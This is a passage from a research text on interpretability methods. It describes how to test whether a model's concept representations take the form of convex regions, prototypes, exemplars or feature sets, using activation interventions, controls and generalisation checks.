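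A good test would also check the map on cases it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear map on new names, it mostly failed. For their context marker, Steele and colleagues used a linear map, measured how much better it did than random directions, and checked that a marker trained on one kind of context also controlled others. A map that had only memorised its training examples would probably fail the last check. These checks make a wrong format much less likely to succeed, though they don't prove that a format is right.

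### A test for each format

In each test below, the researcher would choose the layer, the category and the permitted maps before looking at the results, and would judge success by what the model does afterward. Each test also needs a control, a comparable change that shouldn't matter according to the theory.

| Format | What a method would output | Intervention that should work if the format is right | Result that would refute it |
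|---|---|---|---|
| Convex region | Quality dimensions grouped into domains, a distance, and the category's boundary | Move an activation from one bird to another along these dimensions. The model should treat it as a bird all the way. | The model treats an activation between two birds as something else, and real inputs produce activations like it. |
| Prototype | One average for the category and how far members spread around it | Rearrange the stored birds but keep their average and spread the same. The model's judgements should stay the same. | Judgements change near the birds that moved, although the average and spread did not. |
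| Exemplars | The individual cases behind a judgement and the share each contributed | Remove one robin from the prompt or training data. Judgements about similar birds should change most. | Removing the most similar cases has no more effect than removing distant members of the category. |
| Feature set | A list of features, the salience of each, and a rule for comparing two lists | Add the same feature to two items. The model should rate them as more similar, although the distance between them is unchanged. | The shared feature raises similarity no more than a matched direction that stands for no feature. |
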